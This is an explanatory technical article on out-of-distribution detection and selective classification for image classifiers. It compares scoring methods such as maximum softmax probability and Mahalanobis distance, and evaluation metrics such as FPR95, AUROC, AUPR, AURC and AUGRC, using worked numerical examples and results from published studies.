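# Out-of-distribution detection for image classifiers: balancing in-distribution confidence against the separation of unfamiliar inputs

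## What an out-of-distribution detector does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier can output. An image classifier picks one class from a fixed list for every image it receives. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Without a detector, the classifier labels each selfie as a dish. A detector gives every image a score and rejects those that score too low. The images it should accept are in-distribution (ID), meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training images and belong to one of the known classes. Detectors matter most where a wrong label has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis or driving, and where a person can take over the rejected cases.

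### From image to decision

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and rabbit, is given a photograph of a cat. The network turns the pixels, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called features. Its last layer combines the features into one raw output per class, called a logit. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, write this step as $v = Wz + b$, where $z$ is the list of features, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b$ is a list of learned constants and $v$ is the list of logits for the $K$ classes.

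Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(v_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(v_j)}$$

Suppose the cat photograph produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The class with the largest probability, cat, is the prediction. That largest probability is also the simplest score a detector can use, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

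$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k$$

The detector accepts the image if the score $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $t$. At a threshold of 0.8, it accepts the photograph, and the user sees the label "cat".

Suppose a user now uploads a picture of a car, which is Xia and Bouganis's example of an OOD input for a pet classifier, and the logits are 2, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the predicted class is again cat, but the score of 0.63 falls below the threshold and the detector rejects the image. If the car had produced the logits 4, 1 and 0, the detector would have accepted it as a cat with a probability of 94%. The formula allows this because the three probabilities must add up to one and there is no fourth entry for "none of these". The softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three doesn't change the probabilities, so MSP doesn't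 reflect whether the logits as a whole were high or low. Other detectors, such as those that use the energy score, work from the logits directly and keep that information.

Classifiers can assign high probabilities to meaningless inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average MSP of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. MSP is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an image shows the predicted class. It can still be used in a detector, which only requires that unfamiliar images tend to score lower than familiar ones, whatever the absolute level.

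A detector of this kind need not touch the classifier. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first decide whether an image is in-distribution and then run the original image through the unchanged network to get its label. The detector can withhold a prediction but cannot alter one. (Methods that retrain the network are another matter, since they can change the predictions too.)

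### Three groups of images, two ways to divide them

The pet classifier also mislabels some pets, so the images it receives fall into three groups: ID images it labels correctly, ID images it labels wrongly, and OOD images, for which every available label is wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 720 are ID and labeled correctly, 80 are ID and labeled wrongly, and 200 are OOD.

In the strict sense, OOD detection separates the 800 images of pets from the 200 images of other things. A perfect OOD detector accepts all 800 pets, including the 80 that the classifier mislabels. A user who wants only correct labels needs a detector that accepts the 720 correctly labeled pets and rejects the other 280 images. Rejecting a dog that the classifier labeled a cat helps this user, but an OOD benchmark counts that rejection as a false alarm.

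| Group | Example | OOD detection | Error detection | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ID | Cat labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Misclassified ID | Dog labelled "cat" | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| OOD | Car labelled "cat" | Reject | Not in the test | Reject |

Xia and Bouganis call the task in the last column selective classification in the presence of OOD data. They assign a cost of 0 to accepting a correctly classified ID image, $\beta$ to accepting a misclassified one, and $1-\beta$ to accepting an OOD image, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The aim is a low average cost over the accepted images. With $\beta = 0.5$, the perfect OOD detector in the example still has an average cost of 0.05 (80 mistakes at 0.5 each, spread over 800 images), while a filter that accepts only the 720 correct images has a cost of zero. With $\beta = 0$, only accepted OOD images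 add to the cost. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also lets the user set the relative weight of the two kinds of rejection, because a system abstains on an ID image when it is difficult and on an OOD image when it is unlike the training data.

The right division depends on what happens to the rejected images. If a human labels them, the reason for rejection hardly matters, and the system should reject images it is likely to misclassify as well as the cars. If engineers collect them to find new classes to add, misclassified dogs are unhelpful because the classifier already has a dog class.

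Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most of the OOD literature evaluates the wrong task. Papers in the field typically say their purpose is to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether a score separates one dataset from another. This test rewards a score for accepting ID images that the classifier gets wrong. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept the goal of finding OOD inputs but argue that uncertainty-based scores such as MSP are unsuited to it, because being uncertain about an input's class is different from the input being OOD. For example, a pet classifier should give a low MSP to a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a rabbit, even though the photograph is ID. The two criticisms are compatible. MSP responds to doubt between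 the known classes, so it is a natural score for detecting errors and an indirect one for detecting novelty.

### Three meanings of in-distribution confidence

A claim that a classifier is "confident on in-distribution data" can mean that its scores on ID images are high. It can also mean that the scores rank well, so that right predictions score above wrong ones. Or it can mean that the scores are calibrated, which is to say that they match the accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with an example: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. As a formula, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

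$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A classifier can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, three classifiers might label the same ten pet photographs and each get six right and four wrong.

| Classifier | Score on the 6 right | Score on the 4 wrong | High? | Ranked? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
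| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | No | Yes | No |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | No | No | Yes |

Classifier C is perfectly calibrated, since six of its ten predictions at 0.60 are right, but its scores are useless for finding the four mistakes. Classifier B has low confidence in every prediction, yet a threshold of 0.47 removes every error. Jaeger and colleagues also argue that ranking and calibration are independent requirements, and add that MSP can never satisfy both perfectly. Doing so would require a score of 1 on every right prediction and 0 on every wrong one, but the largest of $K$ probabilities cannot fall below $1/K$.

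Real networks show the same separation. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old 5-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Large networks are not always overconfident, however. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, cite later work that found recent non-convolutional models to be well calibrated.

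Zhu and colleagues also tested how improving calibration affects the ranking. On CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet with focal loss, which puts less weight on images the network already classifies with high probability. The calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 14.98% to 5.66%, while the chance that a right prediction scores higher than a wrong one barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.6%. On CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset with ten classes, label smoothing (training against slightly softened labels) reduced that chance from 90.1% to 81.4%. They argue that such methods lower the confidence of all images together and so erase information about which ones were hard. The effect varies, though, and focal loss slightly improved the ranking on CIFAR-10.

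A user who only wants to accept or reject images may not need calibrated scores. Jaeger and colleagues point out that such a user can choose a cut-off on held-out images, for instance one that filters out 20% of them, and that this works with any score that ranks images well. Calibration is useful when someone reads the score itself, as a doctor might.

None of the three properties refers to OOD images. If cars score 0.40 on classifier B, a threshold of 0.43 separates them perfectly from the pets, even though the pets' scores are low. If cars score 0.99 on classifier A, its high scores on pets don't help detection. OOD detection depends on the gap between the two sets of scores, and measuring that gap requires OOD images as well as ID images.

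### Kinds of shift

An image can depart from the training distribution through semantic shift, where it shows something outside the classifier's list of classes, or through covariate shift, where its appearance changes but its correct class stays the same. In Yang and colleagues' notation, covariate shift changes only the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while semantic shift changes both $P(X)$ and the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$.

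Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the range of unfamiliar inputs with a classifier that tells apes from bears. Test images of ape breeds absent from the training data are an example of covariate shift, and "ape" is still the correct label. Noise, blur and medical images from a different hospital's scanner are other examples. None of the classifier's labels is correct for a meerkat, which is near-OOD because only the animal is new and the scene is still the sort the classifier was trained on. A photograph of a house number is far-OOD because the whole context has changed. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is commonly used as the near-OOD dataset and SVHN, a set of house numbers, as the far-OOD dataset.

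Most researchers reserve the term OOD for semantic shift. Yang and colleagues explain that engineers normally want a classifier to classify an unusual-looking cat correctly, so a detector that rejected the cat would work against the classifier. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might refuse any input that departs from its training data. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some authors also count changes of style, context or domain as OOD.

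Covariate shift is also hard to place in the three groups. A blurred cat belongs to a known class but does not come from the training distribution, so strictly it is neither ID nor OOD. For a user who wants only right answers, the image is acceptable if the classifier labels it correctly. For OOD detection, someone has to decide whether it counts as ID or OOD, and Jaeger and colleagues regard that decision as highly subjective. They also find the word "near" misleading, because a blurred ape is nearer to the training images than any meerkat, yet OOD benchmarks mostly leave such images out.

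### Where the task came from

Classifiers that can abstain are much older than deep learning; Jaeger and colleagues trace the idea to work by Chow in 1957. Out-of-distribution detection in its present form goes back to the baseline paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, released in October 2016 and published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. They posed two problems, predicting whether a classifier has made an error and whether an input comes from a different distribution, and used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for both.

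Maximum softmax probability (MSP) worked well enough to become the standard baseline. On CIFAR-10, a correct prediction scored higher than a wrong one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A CIFAR-10 image scored higher than a scene photograph from another dataset, SUN, 95% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding results were 87% and 91%. The average scores suggest why MSP could help detect both errors and unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 classifier's mean MSP was 80% on its own mistakes and 72% on the scene photographs, so both groups tended to score below correct predictions. The digit classifier did worse at separating digits from letters in printed typefaces, at 85%, and its mean MSP on those letters was 92%.

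The paper is inconsistent about which images the detector must separate from the OOD inputs. In one passage, these are the correctly classified test images, and in another, on the vision experiments, they are all the test images. These are the two divisions in the table of groups above. The choice can matter only a little for CIFAR-10, where the classifier got about 5% of the test images wrong, but for CIFAR-100 it changes how a fifth of the ID images are grouped.

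Later research mostly studied out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and error detection separately. Jaeger and colleagues count four separate fields that all aim to catch a classifier's failures, each with its own metrics and baselines. Some recent work brings OOD detection and error detection back together. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), for example, treats them as complementary and evaluates classifiers on both at once.

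## Measuring a detector: FPR95, AUROC and risk-coverage curves

A detector needs a threshold as well as a score, and the usual way to set one requires only ID images that the classifier did not train on. Suppose that 1,000 such pet photographs are available. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the 1,000 ID images and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Set the threshold $t$ at the 51st lowest score, so that 950 images, or 95%, score at least $t$.
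3. Score a collection of OOD images with the same detector.
4. Count the share of OOD images that also score at least $t$.

The share in step 4 is FPR95. For $M$ OOD images $x_1, \dots, x_M$,

$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[S(x_j) \ge t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 120 of 300 car photographs score at least $t$, FPR95 is 40%. Lower is better.

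The 95% in step 2 holds for any detector because the threshold is chosen to produce it. Even a detector that scored images at random would accept 95% of the pets, along with about 95% of the cars, so this figure doesn't measure how well a detector detects unfamiliar images. On new pet photographs, the accepted share will differ a little from 95% because 1,000 images are only a sample (the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points). It can differ by much more if the new photographs come from other cameras or show other breeds.

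The threshold depends only on ID images, so it stays the same for every kind of OOD image, as it must once the detector is in use. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested two detectors on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, setting each threshold to reject 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. One detector was Liang and colleagues' ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image before taking the MSP. The other was SNGP, a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer.

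| OOD dataset | Accepted by ODIN | Accepted by SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.9% | 5.0% |

A detector's FPR95 depends on the pair of datasets used to measure it. ODIN, for example, looks excellent when tested on Tiny ImageNet but accepts half of the house-number images as in-distribution.

An engineer with spare OOD images can also use them to set the threshold. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tuned ODIN's threshold on CIFAR-100, the share of house-number images accepted fell from 50.9% to 17.0%, but the detector now rejected 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 images. They accept either way of setting the threshold, as long as it doesn't use the OOD images from the final test.

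### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but papers differ on which group is positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID images as positive, so a false positive is an accepted OOD image, as in the procedure above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD images as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images.

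Papers still differ on whether ID or OOD images count as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for comparing detectors, counts ID images as positive, while its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts OOD images as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also counts ID images as positive. Even when a paper states its convention, the 95% in FPR95 may refer to the other group. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, calls OOD images positive but measures FPR95 at the point where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the ID images as ID. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to check which group the 95% refers to in each.

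### AUROC and the rest of the curve

FPR95 describes one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all of them, and it equals the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(S(x_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{OOD}})) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(S(x_{\text{ID}}) = S(x_{\text{OOD}}))$$

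*A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) defines detection performance as the chance that an ID image ranks higher than an OOD image, which makes AUROC a natural way to measure it. Swapping which group counts as positive and flipping the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95.

For a small test set, AUROC can be computed by hand by counting pairs. Suppose four pets score 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, and two cars score 0.95 and 0.50, which makes eight pet-car pairs. The pets at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than both cars, while the pets at 0.90 and 0.60 score higher than only the car at 0.50. The pet scores higher in six of the eight pairs, so AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

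The curve plots the share of ID images accepted (vertical axis) against the share of OOD images accepted (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls. FPR95 is the horizontal position at which the curve reaches a height of 0.95. Two curves can have the same area under them but reach that height at very different horizontal positions, as with the following two invented detectors.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
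|---|---|---|
| Scores of 100 pets | 90 between 0.8 and 1, 10 between 0 and 0.2 | All between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Scores of 100 cars | All between 0.4 and 0.6 | 90 between 0 and 0.2, 10 between 0.8 and 1 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cars accepted when 95% of pets are accepted (FPR95) | 100% | 10% |
| Cars accepted when 90% of pets are accepted | 0% | 10% |
| Pets rejected when 95% of cars are rejected | 10% | 100% |

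Detector A scores a tenth of the pets, perhaps the badly lit photographs, below every car. To accept 95% of pets, it has to accept half of these, and therefore every car as well. Its ROC curve climbs straight to 0.90 before any car is accepted, then stays flat until every car is accepted. Detector B scores a tenth of the cars above every pet. AUROC measures the area under the whole curve and is 0.90 for both detectors. FPR95 depends only on the part near the top, where the lowest-scoring ID images decide the result. A user who can tolerate losing one pet photograph in ten can use detector A without accepting any cars, even though its FPR95 is 100%, the worst possible value.

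The last row of the table gives FPR95 as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. The two detectors rank in the opposite order under this definition, so confusing the two definitions can reverse a comparison.

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring a set of positive scores changes neither. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming of the standard metrics. They simulate two detectors that both separate ID from OOD images perfectly, one with a wide gap between the two groups and one with almost none, where a slightly misplaced threshold would misclassify many images. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1 and averages the rates of false alarms and missed OOD images over all thresholds in that range. A wide gap lowers AUTC, as intended. But stretching the scores towards 0 and 1 can also lower it,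 even when the order of the images, and so every split that a threshold could produce, stays the same. They acknowledge this sensitivity, which makes AUTC a doubtful way to compare scores on different scales, such as MSP and energy.

### When OOD images are rare

FPR95 and AUROC don't depend on the proportion of OOD images a detector receives in use, because both treat ID and OOD images as separate groups. That proportion does greatly affect the share of rejections that are correct. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 40% receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are OOD. It rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID images, which is 495, and 60% of the 100 OOD images, which is 60. Only 60 of its 555 rejections, or about 11%, are correct.

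In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $r$ the share of OOD images rejected and $f$ the share of ID images rejected, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector, with $r = 0.6$ and $f = 0.05$, gives very different results as OOD images become rarer:

| OOD share of 10,000 inputs | OOD images rejected | ID images rejected | Alarms that are right |
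|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 250 | 92% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6 | about 500 | 1% |

A better detection score can raise precision only to a limited extent. Among 10,000 images with an OOD share of 1%, even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise 595 alarms, of which 100 would be correct, for a precision of 17%. The other 495 are the 5% of ID images that the threshold rejects by design. If a person has to check each alarm, the threshold probably has to accept far more than 95% of ID images, and FPR95 is then the wrong metric. A detector with low precision can still be useful. On the same images, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% would accept 9,445, of which 40, or 0.4%, are OOD, so it would remove more than half of the contamination.

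The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on the mix of in-distribution and OOD images. Recall is the share of OOD images rejected. As the threshold rises, recall goes up and precision usually falls. One common way to compute AUPR is to raise the threshold past each OOD image in turn and average the precision at those points. For the four pets and two cars above, the car at 0.50 is rejected first, so precision is 1. Rejecting the car at 0.95 means also rejecting the pets at 0.60 and 0.90, so precision is 2/4. AUPR is the average of these two values, 0.75.

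If each pet photograph appears ten times, there are 40 pets and still two cars. AUROC stays at 0.75, from 60 of 80 pairs. But to reject the second car, the detector must now also reject 20 pets, so precision falls to 2/22. AUPR drops from 0.75 to 0.55, although the detector and its scores haven't changed.

Published results show the same difference in scale. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with MSP as the score, using one OOD image for every five ID images. Across their OOD datasets, average AUROC was 89.3% and average AUPR was 59.2%. A random detector's AUPR equals the OOD share of the images, about 17% in this test, so AUPR figures from test sets with different mixes are not comparable. The AUPR from this test would also be far too high for a system in which one input in a thousand is OOD.

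AUPR also depends on which group counts as positive. Many papers therefore report both AUPR-Out, with OOD images as positive, and AUPR-In, with ID images as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* combines the two into their harmonic mean. AUPR-In is nearly useless when OOD images are rare, because a random detector would score about 99% if 1% of the test images were OOD.

Some papers also report a detection error, the average of the share of ID images rejected and the share of OOD images accepted. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports the smallest value over all thresholds. Liang and colleagues report the value at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, where it equals 2.5 percentage points plus half of FPR95 and so adds no information beyond FPR95. Weighting the two shares equally assumes that half of all inputs are OOD, which would be true for few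 real systems.

### Risk, coverage and AURC

All the metrics so far treat a pet image as one to accept even if the classifier mislabels it, which doesn't suit a user who wants only right answers. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs whose label is wrong, including every accepted OOD image. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk, and the risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

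AURC, the area under this curve, is the average risk. To compute it, rank all $N$ inputs from the highest score to the lowest, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the input at rank $i$ is an error and 0 if it is not. Then

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the risk when the system accepts the top $k$ inputs. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates confidence and distance scores for image classifiers, uses this form.

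Suppose a detector ranks five images in the order correct, correct, wrong, correct, OOD. Accepting only the top image gives a risk of 0, as does accepting the top two. The top three include one error, so the risk is 1/3. Adding the fourth image, which is correct, lowers the risk to 1/4, and adding the OOD image raises it to 2/5. The AURC is the average of these five risks, 0.197. If the detector had ranked all three correct images first, the AURC would be 0.130, the lowest value possible with this classifier and these images. A random order gives an AURC of 0.4 on average, which equals the overall error rate.

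*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the risk for a user who picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Few users choose coverage this way. A hospital that can recheck a tenth of its images, for example, needs to know the risk at 90% coverage, not at 5%. *ShiftGuard* therefore reports the risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% alongside AURC. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of selective prediction in chemistry, also measures how much coverage remains once the user has set a limit on the risk.

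Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main metric for detecting a classifier's failures. Error AUROC, the chance that a correct prediction scores above a wrong one, ignores how many errors there are. Suppose a classifier's four predictions rank as correct, correct, wrong, correct. Error AUROC is 2/3. If a new training method makes the classifier get the last image wrong too, error AUROC rises to a perfect 1, because both errors now rank below both correct predictions. AURC, where lower is better, worsens from 0.146 to 0.208. This difference matters for any method that retrains the classifier, because retraining changes which predictions are wrong.

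AURC's dependence on accuracy also makes it hard to compare between classifiers. Even with a perfect ranking, AURC on a large test set is about 0.005 for a classifier that gets 10% of images wrong and 0.094 for one that gets 40% wrong. A common correction, excess AURC (e-AURC), subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses a relative AURC, which also accounts for the AURC of a random ranking.

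When the test set includes OOD images, the result also depends on their share of the set. Xia and Bouganis point out that whoever deploys the system can choose how much weight to give each of the two kinds of mistake, but knows little about the OOD share and cannot control it. For tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues suggest removing the misclassified ID images so that the result reflects only the OOD images.

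Implementations differ in small ways that affect the numbers:

- Tied scores make the result depend on how the program happens to order the ties. *ShiftGuard* avoids this by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group.
- *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the width of the coverage range it actually covers, which starts at $1/n$ for $n$ predictions instead of 0, and so gets slightly larger values.
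- The same paper warns that pooling predictions from several separately calibrated classifiers can give a quite different AURC from averaging their individual AURCs, because a score of 0.8 from one need not match 0.8 from another.

### Criticism of AURC and the proposed replacement

An error at the top of the ranking is part of every average from $R_1$ to $R_N$, and it weighs most where few images are accepted. In the five-image example, an error at rank 1 adds 0.457 to AURC and an error at rank 5 adds 0.04. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the weights for a very large test set. If an error outscores a share $G$ of all inputs, its weight is

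$$\alpha = -\ln(1 - G)$$

The weights average 1 over all inputs, so AURC is the error rate with more weight on confident errors. The weight is 0.69 at the median score and 4.6 at the edge of the top 1%.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. Their co-author Jaeger had recommended AURC two years earlier. They mainly object that AURC can give a better score to a system that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the method with the worse AURC had both higher accuracy and a higher error AUROC. It had made 446 errors, but just four of them, all with very high confidence scores, accounted for the peaks in its risk curve up to a coverage of about 27%. The images behind these confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC had partly measured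 mistakes in the test set.

They propose to divide by all inputs at every threshold instead of only the accepted ones. The resulting generalised risk is the share of all inputs that are both wrong and accepted. Its average over all coverages is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. For correct, correct, wrong, correct, OOD, the generalised risks are 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, and AUGRC is 0.16. On a large test set, with $a$ for the accuracy and $A$ for error AUROC,

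$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - A)\,a\,(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$$

AUGRC therefore always improves when accuracy or error AUROC improves and the other stays the same. Two rankings of ten predictions with two errors each show the difference from AURC:

| | Errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Errors at ranks 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Error AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.149 |
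| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The choice between AURC and AUGRC affects which methods rank highest. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets, using the FD-Shifts benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, and the top three changed on five of the six when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. They repeated the ranking on 500 resampled versions of each test set, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. They also reject excess AURC as a remedy, because it keeps AURC's weighting and still depends on the classifier's accuracy.

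Some researchers still use AURC-based measures. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, use excess AURC to measure how well malware detectors rank their own errors. They are concerned with confident errors that no analyst reviews, which are the errors AURC emphasises. Zhou and colleagues report the criticism of AURC but continue to use it, and show that finite-sample estimates of it, though biased, converge to the true value.

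Which weighting is better depends on the share of inputs the system will accept. If it accepts 90%, an error in the top 1% of confidence and an error at the median both reach the user and do equal harm, so there is little reason to weight the first almost seven times as heavily, as AURC does. If the system accepts only its most confident few percent, only errors at the very top reach the user, and AURC's weighting is more appropriate. When the coverage is known in advance, the risk at that coverage is more informative than either average.

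AUGRC still doesn't account for some errors being more serious than others. *UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models, proves that AURC stays the same when a minor error and a serious one trade places in the ranking, and that this holds for any metric computed only from the sequence of right and wrong answers. AUGRC in its usual form is such a metric. In the five-image example, swapping the misclassified pet and the OOD image leaves AURC at 0.197. But if accepting an OOD image carries a penalty of 0.8 and accepting a misclassified pet carries one of 0.2, in the scheme of Xia and Bouganis, the swap raises the average penalty from 0.063 to 0.133. Both AURC and AUGRC can use such penalties in place of the zeros and ones, but someone has to choose the values.

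| Metric | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | What share of OOD images gets through when 95% of ID images do? | Results at other thresholds, the rarity of OOD images, the classifier's errors |
| AUROC (ID against OOD) | How often does an ID image outscore an OOD image? | Results at the threshold in use, the rarity of OOD images, the classifier's errors |
| AUPR-Out | How precise are the alarms, averaged over the shares of OOD images caught? | Precision at any OOD share other than that of the test set, the classifier's errors |
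| Error AUROC | How often does a right prediction outscore a wrong one? | The number of errors |
| Risk at a fixed coverage | What share of accepted labels is wrong at this coverage? | Results at other coverages |
| AURC | What is the average risk over all coverages? | Whether a few very confident errors cause the result, and, without cost weights, which errors are expensive |
| AUGRC | What share of all inputs are accepted errors, averaged over all coverages? | The risk at low coverage and, without cost weights, which errors are expensive |

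## Choosing the out-of-distribution test images

A detector's OOD performance depends on which images it is tested on, as ODIN's very different results on Tiny ImageNet and SVHN showed. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside the classifier's classes, so the tester has to choose which OOD images to use.

Most large tests use ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. It has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested an accurate ImageNet classifier, EVA02-L, with 21 detectors on each of eleven established OOD datasets. Even with the best detector for each dataset, FPR95 ranged from 1.2% on a set of plant photographs to 48.2% on IN1k-OOD, a random selection of other classes from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K.

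The ranking of detectors changes too. Zhang and colleagues compared MSP with KNN, which scores an image by how close its features lie to those of training images. On near-OOD images, KNN had the higher AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset (90.6% against 88.0%), but MSP had the higher AUROC with ImageNet-1K (76.0% against 71.1%). None of the roughly 40 methods they tested led on every benchmark.

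### What an average hides

A single OOD dataset also mixes easy and hard classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built a dataset called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which sorts 5,879 images into 64 OOD classes so that a tester can compute FPR95 for each one. The table below gives some of their results for a Vision Transformer (ViT) with three scores. Max-logit is simply the largest logit. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features $z$ lie from the nearest class:

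$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_k \,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average of the training features of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The matrix gives deviations less weight in directions where the features vary a lot.

| NINCO class | Often confused with | MSP | Max-logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 100% | 99% | 98% |
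| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 81% | 79% | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 86% | 95% | 73% |
| Long-tailed silverfish | | 59% | 28% | 8% |
| Mean of all 64 classes | | 51.9% | 37.8% | 27.5% |

Max-logit lowers the mean FPR95 by 14 percentage points but does not improve results on the hardest classes. Mahalanobis has the best mean, but although it accepts fewer than 10% of the images in 29 classes, it accepts more than half in 17 others. A user whose system often receives fur seals would learn nothing useful from the mean of 27.5%. A ViT trained with ImageNet-21K labels, which include "fur seal", identified 92% of the fur seal photographs correctly, so the photographs contain enough information to tell the animals apart.

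Another classifier can fail on different classes. With the same Mahalanobis score, a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) accepted 92% of the silverfish images, while the ViT accepted 8%. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class alongside the mean. With about 90 images per class, each class's result has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so small differences between detectors on one class mean little.

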